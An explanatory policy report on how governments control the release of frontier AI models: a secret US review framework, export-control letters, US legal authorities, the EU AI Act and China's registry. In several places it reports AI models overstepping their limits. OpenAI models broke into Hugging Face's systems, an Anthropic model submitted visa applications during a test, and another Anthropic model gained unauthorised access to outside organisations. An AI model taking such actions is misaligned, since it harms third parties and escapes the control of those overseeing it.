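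A group of trusted partners received the GPT-5.6 models before the public, which resembled the process in the executive order. But officials had not yet finished the framework, and its deadline was more than a month away. OpenAI therefore had no published criteria for who could be a partner, how long the preview would last or what would end it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the Trump administration was unprepared because it had been dismissive of the risks and so had not hired the experts needed for such work. PYMNTS quoted him calling the outcome an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

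How much harm the delay did is debatable. RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. But twelve days is short compared with a lead of several months, and the delay gave the vetted organisations a little time to prepare. The uncertainty probably harms developers more than the delay. A company can plan around a fixed 12-day wait, but it can't easily plan a launch or promise anything to customers when it doesn't know whether the wait will last days or months.

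A White House official told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve releases. This may have been literally correct, because officials can approve a list of customers without signing a document that approves the model. But for an organisation left off the list, the effect is the same as if the government had refused to approve the release.

### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the finished text the next day with a larger group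 that included Microsoft. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also took part, and companies that weren't invited received no official information about it.

The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that the government was not "going to broadcast" everything that was unclassified. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy also argued that the document touched on national security and would change as the technology did. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test, since developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Knowing how long the review lasts or where to appeal wouldn't help a company cheat on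 the test.

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. The table compares the order's text with the account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
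| Are open models included? | No distinction between open and closed | Excluded |
| When does the government get a model? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | In a 30-day review, with a model as close to its public version as possible |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| How is it protected? | Left to the framework | High-security storage, limits on staff access and detailed access logs |
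| Who are the trusted partners? | Chosen jointly by developer and government | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

The access logs are a safeguard because an investigator could later check who had used a model and when, but their value depends on whether anyone outside the reviewing agencies may read them. The high-security storage suggests that the review involves more than a connection to the developer's servers, but it is unclear from the reports who controls that storage and whether officials may use a stored model for anything besides testing.

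Because the government asks for nearly finished models, officials test something close to what customers will use, so the results are more relevant. But they also see the model late, when the developer has less time to fix what they find and its staff may have been using it for months. The framework therefore does little about the dangers of models inside the company.

The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a government can act against them only before their release. The reported wording protects open models "once they've been released", so it might still allow earlier review. The Daily Signal reported a day later that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Politics may have influenced the exclusion. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,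 who advocates open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, though the meeting is not evidence that he changed the text.

Secrecy could undermine the scheme. Companies that hadn't been briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Meanwhile, officials were telling AI companies about plans for a public event to promote the scheme. Secrecy also limits discussion inside the companies. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objected in June that most employees of AI laboratories lack security clearances and would be unable to learn how a classified process worked.

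The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner described uncertainty even about who had access to it. Outsiders therefore depend on developers or leaks to learn which later models went through the review. If a model comes out a month later than expected, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was waiting for the government, fixing a fault or looking for computing capacity.

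### A pledge and a task force

In late September the administration turned to how companies control models internally. After a meeting with Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. By then, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and The New York Times had reported that OpenAI ignored security warnings from its own staff months before the break-in.

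The signatories promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to bring in outside evaluators, to have an independent board committee review progress, and to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

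These commitments cover what happens inside a company before it releases a model, and none of them requires the company to get permission for the release. Alex Pascal, a critic at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress had not agreed on any.

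On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice chairs.

The task force soon went beyond voluntary pledges. It told companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and to fix the problem immediately. A State Department spokesman said it did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) calls the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

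The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report is to cover cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models, so its scope is broader than that of the executive order's cyber threshold. The task force has 120 days for its own work, which would end in mid-February 2027 if they began when it adopted the charter.

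On 3 December, officials and the six signatories agreed dates for the September commitments. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The date for the review by an independent board committee is less firm. The companies "will aim" to hold that meeting by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

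These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its pledges, but a company can meet most of them without showing that its models are safe. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise the company that hired them, especially if it can choose a different auditor next year.

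### Voluntary, licensed or something else

The official description of the framework as voluntary has substantial support, and it would be fair if the executive order were the only evidence. The order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers helped shape the framework, and many companies with less advanced systems appear to fall outside it. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in a statute.

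Critics across the political spectrum, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, call the arrangement de facto licensing, based on what officials have done. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach. The critics' best evidence is the order of events in June. By an official's account, the administration asked Anthropic to pause, Anthropic released its models anyway, and the government then forced them off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a government-vetted list of customers. A developer that had watched both cases would take a serious risk by treating the next request as optional.

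All of this happened before the framework existed, so it doesn't prove that a company will be punished for declining the August version. If a developer released a covered model without the review and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that companies can decline. Outsiders might not recognise such a case, because they don't know which models are covered.

The term "licensing" also implies a more orderly process than existed in June. Licence applicants normally know the criteria, receive a decision with reasons and can appeal, but Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria and no established appeal procedure. For the leading developers of closed models, the system resembled licensing mainly because it was dangerous to proceed without the government's agreement. The term overstates how much control the government had over smaller companies and over open-weight developers,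 whom the framework reportedly excludes.

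## What legal powers let a government stop a release, and what limits them?

Congress has never passed a law that lets the American government block the release of an AI model because it is dangerous, so officials who want to stop a release have to use laws written for other purposes. The most plausible are export controls, which govern sensitive goods and technology going abroad; the Defense Production Act, which secures supplies for national defence; and the emergency powers behind economic sanctions. The Commerce Department used export controls when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

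### Export control

The US Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act confirmed a power the department had long exercised over items with military, intelligence or foreign-policy implications, as the federal appeals court in Washington explained in a case brought by FedEx (D.C. Circuit, 2022). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations covering goods, software and technology. To use these regulations against a model, BIS needs a controlled item, an export of that item, and a rule or letter requiring a licence for it.

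#### The model as a controlled item

A model's weights fit the export control rules best. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". The January 2025 export rule would have put some weights on the control list, but it was rescinded, so Commerce had no list entry to rely on in June.

The June letter covered the models themselves as well as their weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce did not name any item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

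Rozenshtein suggests that a model's dangerous answers might qualify as technology instead, because working attack code could be information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Commerce restricted two named models, not particular answers, and that an answer nobody has requested yet is only potential technology.

The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which the Harvard essay considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. It would work best as a fallback, because if giving customers access counts as releasing a model, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public. The defence is much weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

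#### Access as an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a French engineer in San Francisco studies a model's weights, the law may treat the weights as exported to France. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens or lawful permanent residents. It can affect a developer's own staff, and Rozenshtein warns that enforcing it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worried the government.

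It is much less clear whether the rule covers customers of a hosted model, who receive its answers but not its weights. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown also points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export control to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought BIS lacked that power.

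The export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe that foreigners can unlock a model's hacking abilities, the cautious course is to cut off access first and settle the technical merits later. That explains why officials might want the power to cut off access, but it doesn't show that providing access counts as an export.

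The Harvard essay considers the argument that selling access to a model gradually gives its technology away, because rivals can use distillation to copy the model's abilities from its answers. But BIS does not apply the deemed-export rule to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By that comparison, the possibility of distillation should not make access an export either. Tech Policy Press says the rules are hard to apply because they were designed for one party handing an identifiable item to another, whereas a hosted model is a service that anyone can use at any time.

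Commerce's reading would also affect companies that use AI but don't develop it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check internal tools and automated agents that send requests to a restricted model. An American bank with such a tool might need a licence before an Indian programmer in its New York office could use it.

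#### The letter to a single company

BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS uses these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

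That breadth fits poorly with the regulation Commerce cited, which concerns the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to that concern, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Commerce also cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section is broader, but officials would still have to show that access is an export. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify a blanket ban, they would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

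Such a letter can receive less scrutiny within the government than an ordinary licence application. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that BIS had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

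#### The narrow room for court review

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge asks whether the agency stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons. Congress exempted export control from this review, which leaves only *ultra vires* review (Latin for "beyond the powers"). The challenger must then show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and broke a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition.

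The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard that is. Commerce had put a textile company from Xinjiang on its list of restricted foreign parties, citing forced labour. The company pointed out that the section creating the list mentioned threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The judges still refused to suspend the listing, because the act also lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry it out unless the law prohibits that action, and they found no clear prohibition. They also said that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security. Quoting an earlier case, they compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that rarely succeeds.

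Two parts of the ruling are especially unhelpful to anyone challenging the June letter. Many of the best arguments about access rely on Commerce's own regulations and advisory opinions, but the court doubted that a breach of regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim at all. The court also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have expressly granted the disputed power, so citing the Remote Access Security Act might not help a challenger much. A challenge could therefore fail even if the lawyers who doubt the letter's legality are right about the rules.

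A company can also argue that an order violates the Constitution, because the exemption removes only review under the Administrative Procedure Act. No judge has yet considered any of these arguments in a case about an AI model. Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion argued that the directive exceeded every statute that could conceivably authorize it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned.

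### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. The president can allocate materials, services and facilities, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials, and require companies to provide information and to put certain orders ahead of their other contracts.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how far the Defense Production Act could apply to AI. On a generous reading, the president could require cloud companies to serve government-vetted customers first, or to turn away unvetted ones. The act's power to collect information might also support a duty to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI invoked the act, and nobody had challenged that use in court by the time President Trump revoked the order.

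Mark and Scher doubt that the government could use the Defense Production Act to stop a developer from publishing weights or offering access to a hosted model. Congress wrote the act to increase the supply of things the country needs, whereas blocking a release restricts supply. The act's ban on hoarding scarce materials doesn't help the government block a release, because anyone who has the weights can copy them at will, so they are hardly scarce. The act is better suited to giving the government priority in using a model than to keeping the model from the public.

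### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of many American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

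The act could support an order cutting off named foreign companies or a hostile state. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so whether access is an "export" matters less here. But the act depends on a foreign interest in the property, so it is a poor basis for keeping an American model from American users.

An amendment to IEEPA also protects "informational materials", so that information can keep crossing borders despite sanctions. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers qualified. The Harvard essay calls this arguable and concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export control.

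### The need for authority from Congress

An executive order cannot create a licensing requirement without a statute, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out about Executive Order 14409. Testing a model doesn't give the government power over it either. CAISI, which tests models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Mark and Scher, the institute can set standards and encourage voluntary commitments but cannot punish companies that ignore them.

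Even when officials can point to a statute, its wording may be too vague. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it push the country's electricity supply away from coal. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that approval rules for AI would raise a major question, because private investment in the industry passed $100 billion in 2024.

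The effect of the major questions doctrine on export control is harder to predict. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, but only three of the six relied on the doctrine. Those three wrote that it has no exception for emergency laws and that a connection with foreign affairs did not exempt the tariffs from it. The other three in the majority relied on an ordinary reading of the statute, and the dissenters opposed extending the doctrine to foreign affairs.

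Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) predicts that challengers will use this reasoning against export restrictions. The three justices found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. That argument fits the June letter well, because Commerce had never used export control to withdraw an AI model. But the justices also relied heavily on Congress's exclusive power to tax, and an export ban raises no revenue.

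Courts also have conflicting rules for unclear statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, they read an unclear statute against the government, but under *ultra vires* review, a challenger loses unless the statute clearly forbids what the agency did. A judge hearing a challenge to an export letter would have to decide which approach prevails. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges should stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes may not help the challenger, because it interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, from which export control is exempt.

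Congress could settle the matter by creating a licensing power, but ordinary rulemaking under that power would be slow. According to Mark and Scher, the main stages for a significant rule are a first White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of usually 30 to 60 days, and a final review of up to 90 days. If both reviews run their full length, these stages take 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. In that time, an open-weight developer would probably match a closed model's cyber ability. Congress could shorten the process, and existing law allows exceptions for emergencies and for military or foreign affairs. Without such shortcuts, an agency would struggle to keep its tests current, which helps explain why officials prefer letters and informal requests.

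### Free speech and model approval

A licensing statute would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. Mark and Scher analyse how this would affect approval regulation, under which developers need permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it. They are optimistic that such a system would be legal, but their optimism deserves some caution because they consider it sound policy and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

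#### Which parts of a model are speech?

Mark and Scher consider a model's algorithms and weights separately. People write the algorithms used to train and run a model in readable programming languages, and engineers discuss them much as they discuss other technical ideas. The First Amendment therefore probably protects the algorithms, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. The weights instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably doesn't protect the weights, partly by analogy with object code in *Bernstein v. United States*, an encryption case from the 1990s.

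Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the text a model produces as the speech of the model's user, much as it protects what someone makes with any other expressive tool. They don't expect courts to give the model speech rights of its own.

This division is open to challenge because a language model produces language, so a rule that blocks the weights also blocks everything people would have expressed with them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment covers a language model's output. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

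#### Why an approval scheme might survive

To stop a particular publication, the government must show that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Danger from an untested model would rarely meet that standard. An approval scheme is an administrative prior restraint, which courts treat less harshly if it has certain safeguards. Mark and Scher list four such safeguards. Neither the June directive nor the framework the White House completed in August clearly provides all of them.

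| Safeguard | June directive | August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval or denial | Anthropic received no detailed explanation | The threshold is classified and the text unpublished |
| A prompt decision | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, with no known deadline | A reported 30-day review |
| Review by a court | Very limited under export-control law | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |
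| Burden on the government to justify refusal | Anthropic had to obtain a licence | Unknown |

A scheme doesn't need these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech and is neutral about its content. It must still be substantially related to an important government interest. Mark and Scher think that safety tests of what a model can do, such as deceiving its operators or hacking, might qualify. They point out that courts have often upheld restrictions on what software does, including rules on code for untraceable guns.

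Tests for biological weapons are harder to defend as content-neutral, because the examiner must check whether the model's text contains dangerous instructions. If a court considered such a test content-based, the government would need a compelling interest and narrowly drawn rules. Mark and Scher rely here on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison helps a regulator worried about biological weapons more than one worried about more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping human control, which Mark and Scher concede some courts might find too abstract.

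### The rule against informal pressure

Officials can't avoid the First Amendment by replacing an order with a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent notices to a book distributor listing publications it thought unsuitable for the young. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what the distributor had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the listed books, and their publishers sued. The Court rejected the commission's claim that it was only giving advice and held that its practices were an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

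The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it as a customer. She had allegedly told executives at the Lloyd's insurance market that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they cut ties with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten those others in order to punish or suppress the organisation's speech. To decide whether an official made a threat, courts can consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

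Some of that evidence exists for AI releases. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer volunteer for review. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was describing the consequences of declining a voluntary process, as a regulator with power over the industry.

But both cases concern attempts to suppress speech, and a request to delay a model because it can break into computers may not suppress speech. If Mark and Scher are right that weights are not speech, a developer would have difficulty using *Bantam Books* to challenge a request to withhold them. The developer's argument would be much stronger if officials used the threat of a delay to change a model's political answers or to silence the company's criticism of the government.

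### Why voluntary compliance rarely reaches a court

A developer that agrees to a request usually has no order to challenge. There may be no written reasons or official record, only a phone call or meeting that the participants remember differently. A developer waiting for permission also has good reason to call its decision voluntary, and if it does, the government can quote that statement in court.

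The developer may prefer not to sue anyway. Even an expedited case could take longer than a delay of a few weeks, and the developer will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. HSF Kramer concluded from Anthropic's experience that negotiating may bring faster and better results than litigation. This is sensible advice for a single client, but if every developer follows it, courts will never decide what officials may demand.

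Customers and competitors have less reason to stay quiet, but their claims are harder to prove. An organisation left off the list of early users for GPT-5.6 would have to show that it was excluded because of the government rather than OpenAI's own judgement. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar claim in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which social media users and two states objected to official pressure on platforms to remove posts. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such material, and the plaintiffs could not adequately trace the restrictions to the government, whereas the publishers in *Bantam Books* had the commission's notices as evidence.

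Timing can also make a government's actions hard to challenge in court. Courts generally don't rule on disputes that have ended, apart from some that are short and likely to recur, and officials can end a dispute by granting access. A formal penalty that stays in force is easier to challenge. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge found the measure unlawful in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). An unwritten request to wait two weeks could do comparable damage to a product launch but end before a judge had read the complaint.

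## How do the European Union, China and Britain control releases?

The European Union (EU) and China both have rules written for AI, so their officials don't have to stretch export controls or emergency powers to cover a release. In the EU, a developer can release a model without prior approval, but the European Commission can later order it off the market. In China, a company must pass a security assessment, which includes political questions, before it offers a chatbot to the public. Britain has no such law and relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing.

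### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can contest this. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American export rule of January 2025.

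A developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use four powers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the documents are not enough or when it suspects a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or to the source code.
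- Article 93 lets it request that a developer comply with the act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

A company can't safely ignore the early steps, because the Commission can fine it just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

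Article 93 comes closest to release control. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can have a model restricted or withdrawn without meeting that condition, as long as the step is "necessary and appropriate". This gives officials considerable discretion, though EU courts would also expect the measure to be proportionate. A restriction would apply to the EU market, so a company could comply by blocking customers located there, which would not have satisfied the American order of June 2026.

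Companies have better access to the courts under EU law than under American export control. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul any other binding decision. Measures under Article 93 are called "requests", but a company could probably challenge one, because the Commission can fine it for refusing. However, cases often last more than a year, and suing doesn't suspend the measure unless the court grants an interim order, so a company could win after its model had become obsolete.

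RUSI contrasts the EU's published legal basis for examining models with the classified threshold in the American executive order. But the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. RUSI also finds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

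### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the questions concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies'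 voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Bloomberg's sources say formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of early December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

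Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act applies at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The outcome may depend on whether the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have strong powers over released models but little power over the unreleased ones that companies use internally.

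### China's registry

In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which require a security assessment and registration for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". These terms cover almost any chatbot open to the public. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt.

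The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the registry and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission. Companies need two registrations, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, by lawyers at Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). They file their algorithms with the national CAC and apply to its provincial office to register the generative AI service. The national CAC then completes the service's filing. An app that only calls a registered model needs just a simpler local registration. Live products must display the model's name and registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert.

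The registry has grown quickly, from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies also use the system. Apple's AI service completed a filing in November that extended it to tablets and laptops, according to a Yicai headline.

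The numbers show that political control has not prevented a large domestic AI industry from developing. The CAC announces only successes, so the numbers don't include how many services failed, changed their answers to pass or never applied.

In February, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving applicants individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies that fail can wait longer. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose product failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff asked other companies and guessed what to change. The product passed on the second attempt, and the process took months.

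China's AI registry works much like a licensing system, but the government calls the process a filing. A company may therefore be unable to rely on China's general law on licensing, which requires officials who refuse a licence to give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal.

### How politics enters the test

The Interim Measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. They also forbid content that many other countries restrict, such as material promoting terrorism.

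A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, turned these principles into a test, and a national standard with a similar approach succeeded it in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, including breaches of socialist values, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company prepares questions covering these risks and checks the model against them:

| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Result needed |
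|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% of the sample |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% of the sample |

The last group includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a company's model must therefore answer many political questions in a way that officials will accept, rather than refuse them all. Under the standard, a company also shouldn't train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

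Chinese models answer questions about Chinese politics differently from foreign models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 such questions to both. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but its finding is consistent with the academic study.

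Neither comparison isolates the effect of the registry. Chinese models learn partly from a Chinese internet that officials have censored for decades, so they might avoid some subjects even without a test. However, Pan and Xu found more censorship from the Chinese models in English too, where the training data should be more varied. Deliberate choices by developers are therefore probably part of the explanation, and a developer that needs approval has an obvious reason to make them.

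China's restrictions on models also affect people outside the country. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights". A foreign company that downloads the weights gets those restrictions too, but it can try to remove them. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on censored subjects and published the result. Within China, officials have less reason to worry about altered models, because people still need monitored platforms to reach a large audience.

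### China's new controls on exports

The registry controls what companies offer to the Chinese public, but it isn't designed to control whether they publish weights for the rest of the world. Webster argues that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider those models too dangerous to release.

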